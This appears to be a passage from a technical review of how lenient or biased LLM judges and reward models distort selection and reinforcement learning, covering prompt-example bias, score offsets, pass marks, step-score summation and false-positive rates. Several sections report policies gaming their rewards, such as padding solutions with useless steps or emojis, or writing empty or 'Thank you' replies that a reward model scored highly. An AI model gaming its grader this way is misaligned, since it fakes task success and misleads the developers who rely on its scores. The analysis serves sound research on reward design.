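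Developers often include a few graded examples in a judge's prompt. If most of them are approvals, they could bias the judge toward approving, as a surplus of positive training labels would. A judge that estimated the base rate from three "Yes" verdicts and one "No" would add log 3, or 1.10, to its log-odds of approving. If the counts were reversed, it would subtract the same amount.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this with answers to questions about videos. A video model wrote the answers, and Llama 3.1 8B compared each one with a reference answer and returned "Yes" or "No", whichever was more probable. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and another language model settled their disagreements. By the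 final labels, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were acceptable.

The rates for good and bad answers below follow from the error counts in the study.

| "Yes" examples out of four | NExT-QA: all accepted | Good accepted | Bad accepted | MSVD-QA: all accepted | Good accepted | Bad accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 73% | 38% | 64.0% | 76% | 42% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 63% | 46% | 61.5% | 69% | 48% |
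| 2, different examples | 55.0% | 68% | 38% | 66.0% | 79% | 44% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 94% | 76% | 83.0% | 90% | 71% |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With three "No" examples, the rate was within 1.5 points of the consensus on both datasets.

The jump looks like an offset, because three "Yes" examples made the judge much more willing to approve answers but not clearly worse at telling good ones from bad. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the average scores of good and bad answers with these examples are 0.84 standard deviations apart on NExT-QA and 0.71 on MSVD-QA, within the range of 0.43 to 0.95 for the other sets of examples.

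Ahmad and colleagues suggest that "No" examples did not lower acceptance because the judge already leaned towards approval. "Yes" examples would add to that lean, while "No" examples would first have to cancel it. Their results give this little support. With balanced examples, the judge was 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 points below the human consensus in three cases and 2.5 points above it in the fourth, so there was no consistent lean to cancel. Under the bell-curve assumption, a shift equal and opposite to the one from the "Yes" examples would have cut acceptance on NExT-QA from about 55% to about 20%. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which would have shown whether the "No" examples changed them at all.

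The evidence is also limited. Only one set of examples had three "Yes" verdicts and only one had three "No" verdicts. The study used the same sets for both datasets, so the second dataset is not an independent repeat. The set with three "Yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix could not matter this much, because acceptance differed by only about 9 points between question types.

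They also tested prompts with a single example. Acceptance averaged 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA when the example's verdict was "Yes" than when it was "No". Each average covers only two examples, though, and on NExT-QA one "Yes" example led to slightly lower acceptance than one "No" example (58.4% against 58.7%). The video model also saw the example in this test, so its answers may have changed too.

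Their remedy is easy enough to adopt even if their explanation is wrong. They recommend balancing the verdicts in the examples, averaging results over at least four sets of examples, including a run with no examples, and checking the judge against human labels. Averaging matters because results also depended heavily on which examples were chosen. With one example, acceptance on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five choices of example. The best choice gave a gain of 16.1 points over using no example, but the average gain was 5.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

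The judge was still unreliable when given balanced examples, accepting 38% to 48% of the bad answers and only 63% to 79% of the good ones. Correcting the probabilities of the answer words might also remove the offset, but Ahmad and colleagues did not try it.

Unbalanced examples may have contributed to other results. Jain and colleagues' prompt for their judges included a worked example with the verdict "valid", and they did not test a version with an "invalid" verdict. A preference for the word "Yes" can't explain their findings, because their judges answered "valid" or "invalid". It also can't explain the high video ratings, which were numbers.

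### Agreeable training and strict judges

Developers train chat models partly on human approval, and people may prefer assistants that agree with them. A model that learns to agree with people might also approve of other models' work. Jain and colleagues use "agreeableness bias" to mean a high true positive rate combined with a low true negative rate, but they did not test whether training on human approval causes it. A direct test would compare the same model as a judge before and after that training, with the same prompt and responses.

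The simplest version of this explanation doesn't account for strict judges. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are chat models too, yet on the computer tasks both were more likely to reject a success than to accept a failure. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, wrong acceptances made up only 41% of the errors by GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Gemini figure may partly reflect favouritism, since another Gemini model had written the answers.

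The same model can also be too strict on one task and too lenient on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated videos 0.40 points below the human average in Tang and colleagues' larger test set. Adding a rubric raised its correlation with the human ratings from 0.49 to 0.59 but widened the gap to 0.58 points. On the computer tasks, it erred slightly towards approval, accepting 13.8% of failures and rejecting 9.8% of successes. If training does make models agreeable, the task and the prompt can evidently outweigh that effect.

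The strictest scorer in these studies, AceMath-7B-RM, is a trained reward model rather than a prompted judge. It scores mathematical solutions, and it wrongly accepted 2.0% of bad ones and wrongly rejected 39.2% of good ones. Gupta and Joshi take these rates from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which proposes a way to correct training for a scorer's known error rates. The bad solutions in this test were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to reject than a model's natural mistakes.

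AceMath-7B-RM has a J of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the lenient MATH500 verifier, although the two were measured on different tests. AceMath-7B-RM's main fault seems to be that its pass mark is too strict. If the scores follow bell curves, as assumed, a pass mark halfway between the average scores of good and bad responses would accept 88% of the good responses and 12% of the bad, for a J of 0.76.

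## When a general rise in scores changes training and when it cancels

A scorer can overrate every response to a prompt by the same amount and still train a policy correctly, because many training methods use only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Overrating does harm when training depends on more than those differences, such as when it applies a pass mark, sums scores over steps or shares a baseline between prompts.

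### Why an offset usually cancels

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a best policy that a formula gives exactly. If λ is the weight of the penalty, then for each prompt

best policy = starting policy × exp(score / λ) / Z

where Z is the total of the other terms over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding an amount c to all of a prompt's scores multiplies every term by exp(c / λ). It multiplies Z by the same factor, so the two cancel.

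Suppose the starting policy writes response A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, their scores are 2 and 1, and λ is 0.5. The terms are 0.2 × e⁴ = 10.9 and 0.8 × e² = 5.9, so the best policy writes A 65% of the time. If both scores rise by 1, the terms become 80.7 and 43.7, and the best policy still writes A 65% of the time. The offset can differ between prompts because each prompt has its own Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma and uses the formula to train policies directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

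GRPO removes the offset when it subtracts the group mean. Best-of-N ignores it, because the highest-scoring response stays the highest.

The formula describes where training should end, but an offset can still make it harder to get there. Training samples responses and adjusts the probability of each in proportion to its score. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of a prompt's responses add up to 1 and cannot all rise. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits this result to Williams's work of 1992. But the constant does make individual updates noisier.

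Suppose a policy writes A or B with equal probability, and A scores 1 while B scores 0. Sampling A raises A's logit, the number that the model converts into A's probability, by 0.5 (times the learning rate), and sampling B leaves it unchanged. The average update is 0.25, and the standard deviation is also 0.25. If both scores rise by 10, the two updates become 5.5 and −5. Their average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.25, so training would need 441 times as many samples for an equally precise estimate. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, prevents this increase in variance.

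In small simulated environments, *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that policies trained with low constant baselines tended to get stuck on inferior behaviour. Raising every score while the baseline stays fixed has the same effect as lowering the baseline.

### Pass marks

An offset does not cancel if a threshold first turns the scores into pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a scorer gives four responses the log-odds below and passes any response above 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Training the scorer on 80% positive labels then adds 1.39 to each response's log-odds.

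| Response | Log-odds | Verdict | Log-odds plus 1.39 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1 | 3.39 | 1 |
| B | −0.50 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| C | −1.00 | 0 | 0.39 | 1 |
| D | −1.20 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |

With the original verdicts, GRPO gives A an advantage of 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. After the offset, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. If GRPO used the log-odds instead of the verdicts, the advantages would be 1.70, −0.25, −0.64 and −0.80 both before and after the offset. The scorer still ranks the four responses correctly, so raising the pass mark by 1.39 would restore the original verdicts.

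An offset can also create a training signal where there was none. Four responses with log-odds of −0.5, −1, −2 and −3 would all fail, but adding 1.39 to each would make the first two pass. Training would then favour those two, which are more likely to be good than the others but are still probably bad.

A lenient judge can leave many groups without a training signal by passing every response in them. The judge in the earlier table of 100 responses accepted 88%, although only 60% were good. If its verdicts on different responses were independent, it would pass all the responses in 36% of groups of eight, compared with 1.7% for a perfect judge. Real prompts vary in difficulty, which makes unanimous groups more common with either judge.

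*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, groups with almost no variation in reward were most concentrated where the average reward was close to 1. This would suggest that the policy had mastered those tasks if the scorer were sound, but a lenient scorer can produce the same pattern while many of the responses are still bad.

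The usual remedies don't recover the lost ranking. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects groups with identical rewards and samples again, according to *EP-GRPO* (2026). This avoids wasting updates, but the model still learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all pass. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding artificial failures to a group in which every response passed. With eight passes and one added failure, each pass gets an advantage of 0.33 and the failure gets −2.67. Training therefore reinforces all eight real responses equally, including any that passed by mistake.

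### Probabilities bunched near 1

A developer can avoid the pass mark by using the scorer's probabilities as rewards, but a positive offset in log-odds then narrows the gaps between high scores. For example, log-odds of 3 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 0.953 and 0.881, a gap of 0.072. Adding 1.39 to both log-odds raises the probabilities to 0.988 and 0.967 and shrinks the gap to 0.020. If λ is 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better response against the other by 4.2 without the offset and by 1.5 with it.

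Gaps between weak responses can widen instead. Log-odds of −1 and −2 correspond to probabilities 0.15 apart, and adding 1.39 to both widens the gap to 0.24. The offset therefore weakens the incentive to improve good responses and strengthens it for poor ones. Using log-odds as the reward would avoid both changes.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which widens small gaps again. If the scorer's errors had shrunk along with the real differences, this would roughly restore the original advantages. But errors that enter later, such as rounding, don't shrink, so the division enlarges them too. Four responses that score 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98 get advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as if one had passed and three had failed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, division keeps only the sign of the gap.

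When all of a group's scores are similar, a tiny gap between them, which may be pure noise, gets as much weight as a large gap would. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *REINFORCE++* that advantages explode in this case, but no advantage in a group of N can exceed √(N − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley–Terry reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts from Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlap slightly. In mathematics, where each answer scored 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

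*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) explains why. In a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50 unless all the rewards are equal, so dividing by it changes little. When the reward is the share of 40 people who named a recommended item, the division can make an item named by one person count as much as an item named by all 40. One training run with such rewards diverged, but another trained normally with a control on length, so the problem is a worst case, not the usual result. Neither study tested small gaps that came from positive-score bias.

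### Slow learning from an accurate scorer

Without the division, small gaps slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates the speed of training to reward variance, which measures how widely the scores vary among responses the policy is likely to write. A constant offset doesn't change this variance, but squeezing probabilities towards 1 can. In the four-response example, the offset lowers the variance of the probabilities from 0.068 to 0.026 and the variance of the verdicts from 0.19 to zero.

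Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount. The minimum grows in proportion to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times longer. This holds both for the score used in training and for the true quality of the responses. The reason is that low variance makes the gradient small, and also keeps it from growing quickly as training proceeds. The theorem covers models that write one token at a time, but assumes exact gradients and extremely small updates. It also sets only a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

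Razin and colleagues also proved two theorems that compare scorers, but only for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. The first shows that, for any starting policy, one scorer can rank every pair of responses correctly and still take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, because it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, while another can rank almost every pair wrongly and improve the policy much faster, because it gives one very good response a much higher score than the rest. The second shows that which of two scorers works better can depend on the starting policy. In best-of-N, by contrast, a scorer that ranks perfectly is always optimal, however small the differences between its scores.

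In experiments, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and treated the scores of the reward model ArmoRM as the true quality of its responses. Five other reward models, trained on different mixtures of comparisons, supplied the rewards. A sixth scorer kept ArmoRM's ranking but reduced the gaps between its scores. They put all the scorers on a common scale because multiplying every score by a constant would also change the variance.

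| Scorer | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's responses ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model with the highest variance | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained reward model with the lowest variance | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the scorer with smaller gaps improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with ranking accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a handful of scorers.

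Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a second experiment, which used publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the reward model's own scores, but its poor accuracy kept true quality from rising as much. Razin and colleagues did not test offsets, although their scorer with smaller gaps resembles one whose probabilities have been pushed towards 1 by an offset.

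### Step scores that add up

An offset cancels only if every response to a prompt receives the same amount. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a coding task in which a response without any code always gets −0.25, while grading errors shift the rewards of the other responses. Suppose a group has one working program that scores 1, one faulty program that scores 0, and two responses without code. The mean is 0.125, so the faulty program is below average. If both programs' rewards rise by 0.5, the mean becomes 0.375 and the faulty program scores 0.5, which is above average, so training makes it more likely.

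Adding up step scores causes a similar problem. If a process reward model scores every step too high by b, a solution with T steps gains bT. With b = 0.3, a solution of 5 steps gains 1.5 and one of 20 steps gains 6. Subtracting the group mean removes only the average gain, so the longer solution still gains 4.5 more than the shorter one. In the formula for the best policy, each extra step multiplies a solution's weight by exp(b / λ), which is about 20 if λ is 0.1. Adding a filler step that deserves a score of zero would then make a solution more probable under that policy if the starting policy had more than about a 1 in 20 chance of writing the step.

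Step scores that are probabilities can't be negative, so even a perfect scorer rewards correct steps that add nothing to the solution. A general rise in scores increases the reward for this padding.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report a severe case of this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, an older method that estimates the baseline with a second model. The reward was 5 points for a correct final answer plus the sum of the step scores. The process reward model had learned from labels produced by the lenient rule described earlier, which counts a step as good if any of eight completions succeeds.

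With the final-answer reward alone, accuracy on MATH problems rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one epoch. The policy had learned to write many short, useless steps, some just a word or an emoji, and one such solution earned 146 points. Its early steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while an emoji, "ready" and "nothing" scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The scorer ranked the useless steps far below the others, but even at 0.12 points each, 42 of them earn as much as a correct answer.

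Standardising the step scores only delayed the failure. Accuracy was 29.7% after two epochs and 12.4% after five. Gao and colleagues proposed two other remedies:

- Clip subtracts a threshold from each step score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then earn nothing and bad ones cost points, so padding can't raise the total. A general rise in scores would require a higher threshold, or bad steps would also get zero.
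- Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, and ignores the final step. In a solution of two or more steps, everything cancels except the score of the first step. An offset then counts once, whatever the length of the solution, and cancels between responses as usual.

The two remedies together prevented the collapse, and accuracy reached 31.4%. This was less than a point above the result for the final-answer reward alone, so the step scores added little to accuracy.

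*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. Raising every step score by b therefore raises the solution's score by b, regardless of the number of steps. The offset can still affect how training treats individual steps, because it shifts the credit for steps up to and including the worst one, while later steps still get no credit or blame.

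In one study, researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of mostly positive human labels, and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they summed the scores for the steps in each solution, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average result on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. When they used the lowest step score instead, the average reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 that came from checking final answers alone. Planning steps scored well, so summing the scores taught the policy to plan without solving the problem. The failure came from differences between kinds of solution step as well as from the number of steps.

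Subtracting too much from scores can favour solutions with fewer steps. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other responses' average step score at every step, a solution with more steps lost more than one with the same total score and fewer steps. The policy eventually wrote each solution as a single, very long step.

Using the lowest score also didn't stop the policy from exploiting errors in the process reward model. Around step 270, the policy began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or empty ones, and the reward model scored them highly, which an offset in the scores doesn't explain. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3.

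### Comparing different prompts

Some methods compare a response with responses to other prompts. The simplest form of Hu and colleagues' method samples one response per prompt and subtracts the batch's average score from each response's score. An offset that is the same for every prompt still cancels, but one that varies between prompts does not. Suppose a bad response to prompt P scores 3 and a good one scores 4, while a bad response to prompt Q scores 0 and a good one scores 1. If the batch average is 2, a bad response to P gets +1 and a good response to Q gets −1, so training reinforces the bad response and discourages the good one.

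If the current policy wrote the responses, these errors average out over many samples for the same reason that a constant does. They still add noise, though the amount may be modest. Hu and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose scores can have a different offset for each prompt. Training with one response per prompt scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, compared with 46.8 for GRPO with four. For harder reasoning tasks, they recommend subtracting each prompt's mean score, which removes its offset, and then dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which avoids magnifying tiny differences between scores for the same prompt.

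The errors don't average out if the responses come from another policy, such as an earlier version of the model. Suppose the current policy writes A and B equally often, but 80% of the stored responses are A, and every response has a surplus of 1 point. On average, the surplus raises A's logit by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Training therefore makes A more likely even if A is no better than B, so the surplus pushes the policy to imitate the stored data.

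A baseline that rises with the scores prevents this. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) analyse a broad class of methods that learn from stored responses with a KL penalty. They prove that the best policy can remain stable under further training only if the method reweights whole responses or uses the prompt's average reward after the penalty as its baseline. They also show that deliberately shifting the baseline can help when the stored responses cover only some of the possible responses, because it makes the policy more cautious about the rest.

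*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives formulas for how a shifted baseline affects the weights of passes and failures. If half of a prompt's responses pass and the baseline is 0.5, each pass has a weight of 0.5 and each failure has a weight of −0.5. If all scores rise by 0.2 and the baseline stays the same, the weights become 0.7 and −0.3, so the policy learns more from passes than from failures.

When training data is filtered by a fixed score, a general rise in scores lets worse responses through, as it does with a pass mark. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score at least 0.8, intending each to have at least an 80% chance of being good. If bias adds 1.39 to the log-odds, a response with a 50% chance also scores 0.8 and is kept. If the offset varies between prompts, the filter is also stricter for some prompts than for others, as with Meta's chat characters. Keeping the highest-scoring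 quarter of each prompt's responses would avoid this, but it would also keep bad responses to any prompt that the policy always answers badly.

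## How wrongly approved answers mislead selection and training

Subtracting a baseline removes any bias shared by all responses to a prompt, but it can't correct a mistake about one of them. Suppose a policy writes one right answer and three wrong ones, and a judge passes the right answer and one of the wrong ones. The verdicts are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then reinforces the wrongly approved answer as strongly as the right one.

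The harm depends on how the developer uses the verdicts and on whether the judge's mistakes are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### The limit on best-of-N

In best-of-N the policy stays the same, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a judge passes every good response and a share α of the bad ones, so that α is its false positive rate. If p is the base rate, a share p of all responses are good and pass, and a share (1 − p)α are bad and pass. With enough samples, at least one response will almost certainly pass. If the developer picks at random among those that do, the chance of getting a good one approaches

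p / (p + (1 − p)α)

Agrawal and colleagues prove this limit as part of their argument for PRISM. With a base rate of 0.3, the chance of selecting a good response is limited to 36% at a false positive rate of 0.75 and 81% at a rate of 0.1. The more lenient judge all but reaches its limit with four samples, so further samples add almost nothing. With the stricter judge, the chance is 68% with four samples and 81% with sixteen.

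A judge that never passes a bad response has no such limit, even if it rejects most of the good ones. Compare two judges with the same J of 0.3. The strict judge passes 30% of good responses and no bad ones, while the lenient judge passes every good response and 70% of the bad ones. If nothing passes, the developer picks at random. With a base rate of 0.3, the chances of ending up with a good response are:

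| Samples | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 47% | 38% |
| 16 | 83% | 38% |
| 64 | Over 99% | 38% |

J is therefore a poor guide to choosing a judge for best-of-N with many samples. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are good, matters instead. The limit above is the precision of a judge that accepts every good response and 75% of bad ones. If the judge accepts only 96% of good responses, precision falls slightly, from 36% to 35%.

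The limit also assumes yes/no scores with ties broken at random. With graded scores, the result depends on which responses score highest. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a developer can reach depends on how the scorer performs when its pass mark is strict enough that almost no bad responses pass. Graded scores can do better than the limit if most of the top-scoring responses are good, but they can also do worse. For example, if 1% of bad responses score higher than any good one and the base rate is 0.3, a batch of 100 samples has an even chance of containing such a response. A batch of 1,000 will almost certainly contain one, so best-of-N would nearly always choose a bad response.

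The base rate in the formula is the policy's success rate on a single prompt. Using an average over many prompts gives too high a limit. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of solving each prompt in one half of the set and never solves the others. The average base rate is 0.3, and with a false positive rate of 0.1 the formula gives a limit of 81%. The true limit is 94% on the first half and zero on the second, or 47% overall.

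### Random errors shrink the training signal

Training uses many verdicts, so random errors can average out. Errors are random in this sense if the judge is equally likely to misjudge any good response, and equally likely to misjudge any bad one, whatever else the response contains. Gupta and Joshi write the average score as

average score = false positive rate + J × truth

where truth is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The false positive rate acts as an offset, which the group mean removes. The average difference between good and bad responses shrinks from 1 to J.

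A judge that accepts 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones has a J of 0.21, the difference between the two rates. The judges that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback were much like this. If half the answers are good, the mean score is 0.855. When that mean is subtracted from each score, good answers average +0.105 and bad ones −0.105, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for a perfect judge.

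GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that for large groups

average advantage of good responses − average advantage of bad responses = J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the judge's pass rate. Here q is 0.855, the standard deviation is 0.352 and the difference is 0.60. For a perfect judge it would be 1 / 0.5 = 2. The division therefore leaves 30% of the perfect judge's signal instead of 21%. It enlarges the random part of the advantages by the same factor, so the judge has not become any more informative.

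On average, training makes good responses more likely when J is above zero and bad responses more likely when J is below zero. At zero, it favors neither. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that a J of 0.5 would roughly double the number of steps needed.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, changing the test results at random and running each setting five times. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After two passes through the training problems, it solved 20.8% with correct rewards, 18.6% with a J of 0.7, 13.4% with a J of zero and 0.16% with a J of −0.1. The runs were too short to show whether models trained on noisy rewards would eventually catch up.

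Even in theory, they catch up only without a KL penalty. With one, the policy stops improving when the reward for moving further no longer exceeds the penalty. If training uses the verdicts without dividing by the standard deviation, the best policy has

odds of a good response = starting odds × exp(J / λ)

Suppose the starting policy is right 30% of the time and λ is 0.1. With a judge whose J is 0.21, the best policy is right 78% of the time, however long training runs, compared with more than 99.9% with a perfect judge.

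### Errors that repeat

Many scorers make the same mistake each time they see the same answer. A test suite that misses a bug will pass the same faulty program whenever the policy writes it, so the policy earns the same reward for that program as for a correct one.

In this case, the best policy multiplies the weight of every passing response by exp(1 / λ), whether or not it deserved to pass. Training moves probability from failing responses to passing ones but doesn't change the proportions among the passing ones. As λ shrinks, the share of good responses approaches the judge's precision, which is also the limit on best-of-N. For the judge that accepts 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, the best policy is right only 35% of the time, compared with 78% if the errors were random and occurred at the same rates.

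*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes this as filtering the set of accepted responses without changing its composition. It adds that real training may behave differently because updates for one prompt change parameters that the model uses for all prompts, and developers often use little or no KL penalty. What the model learns on other prompts can therefore suppress or amplify wrongly approved answers.

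Amplification is most dangerous when the wrong approvals share a feature that the policy can reproduce on any prompt. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good responses, every bad response with some irrelevant feature, and 5% of other bad responses. If 2% of the policy's bad responses have the feature, the false positive rate is only 6.9% and J is 0.88. But a bad response with the feature earns 1, while a good one without it earns 0.95 on average. If the policy starts out right 30% of the time and λ is 0.1, the best policy writes bad responses with the feature 7% of the time. If λ is 0.01, it writes them 87% of the time. The false positive rate rises as the policy changes, so the J that the developer measured before training no longer applies.

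*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested errors of this kind on arithmetic problems. The damage depended mainly on how often the policy initially showed the rewarded behaviour and how well that behaviour matched correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one such error cut accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with correct rewards, while another left it stuck at 64.3%. When a similar feature earned the reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

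A lower false positive rate before training did not guarantee a better trained policy. In one test, the scorer accepted wrong numbers close to the right answer, and the false positive rate rose almost to 1 during training. When the researchers made the scorer accept such numbers on only one side of the right answer, the initial false positive rate fell but the trained policy got worse, apparently because the scorer rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

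### False positives against false negatives

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage in training as well as in best-of-N. The evidence on training is less clear.

Rad and colleagues compared the two kinds of error at the same J of 0.3. With no false positives and 70% false negatives, the policy solved 16.0% of the problems. With 70% false positives and no false negatives, it solved 14.6%. They relate this to a theoretical result that, late in training, the error rate falls faster if there are no false negatives. But that result would favour the policy trained with false positives, which did worse.

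Their formula for the advantages offers a better explanation. A strict judge passes few responses from a mostly wrong policy, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the signal. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the difference in average advantage between correct and incorrect responses would be 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight, which narrows the difference to about 0.75 against 0.60, because the strict judge would reject every response in 73% of groups. This assumes that all the prompts are equally hard. At an accuracy of 87.2%, the figures would swap and false negatives would do more harm. Which kind of error does more harm at equal J may therefore depend on how accurate the policy is.

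Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* that accuracy falls faster with false negatives (correct answers rejected) than with false positives (wrong answers approved). Rad and colleagues concluded the opposite. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the reward. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They varied each error rate from 0 to 50%, sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt, and fitted an equation to the final accuracies.

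Their equations give this claim little support. The predicted changes in final accuracy, compared with a perfect checker, are:

| Model | 50% false positives only | 50% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | −14.1 points | −9.7 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters | +4.9 points | +2.6 points |

False positives do more harm for the smaller model. With a perfect checker and eight responses per prompt, the equations predict accuracies of 40% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger. For the larger model, the equation implies that either kind of error on its own would improve training, which is hard to believe at a rate of 50%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they advise caution about the improvement they found at moderate rates of false positives. False positives were relatively worse for the smaller, weaker model, as expected from the advantage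 formula, but single runs are weak evidence of this.

Sampling more responses per prompt partly made up for the reward errors. With 30% errors in each direction and 64 responses, the larger model did better than it had with correct rewards and four responses.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports that policies can tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs, with all the test results reversed for randomly chosen groups. Reversing 20% of the groups left the average validation score within 1 percentage point of the score with correct rewards, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger. At 40%, the score fell substantially.

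Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise because it negates each advantage without scrambling the order of the responses. If 20% of the groups have the wrong sign, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one. In experiments that instead changed 10% of the individual responses or test results, the best validation scores fell by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models, though most of these settings had only one or two runs.

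The same study varied the rates of false positives and false negatives separately, but its design could not show which kind of error was worse. For each group, one random decision determined whether all the failures became passes, and another determined whether all the passes became failures. If only one of these changes occurred, every response in the group got the same score, so the group provided no training signal. Swapping the two error rates therefore left the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a small penalty for missing code.

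Results were less reassuring when the policy trained on language models' predictions of whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best validation score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the good programs, but the smaller judge had lower precision. This suggests that false positives caused the harm. However, each judge graded a different policy's programs in a single run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the policy's.

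### Whether the policy can learn the error

The most careful test of naturally occurring false positives found almost no harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a set of automatically generated tests (about 105 per task). Each test set had five training runs of 400 steps with no KL penalty.

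The weak tests gave training rewards 8.37 points higher than the stricter ones. On held-out tasks graded with the stricter tests, the policies trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the stricter tests, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Two other small models showed a similarly limited effect.

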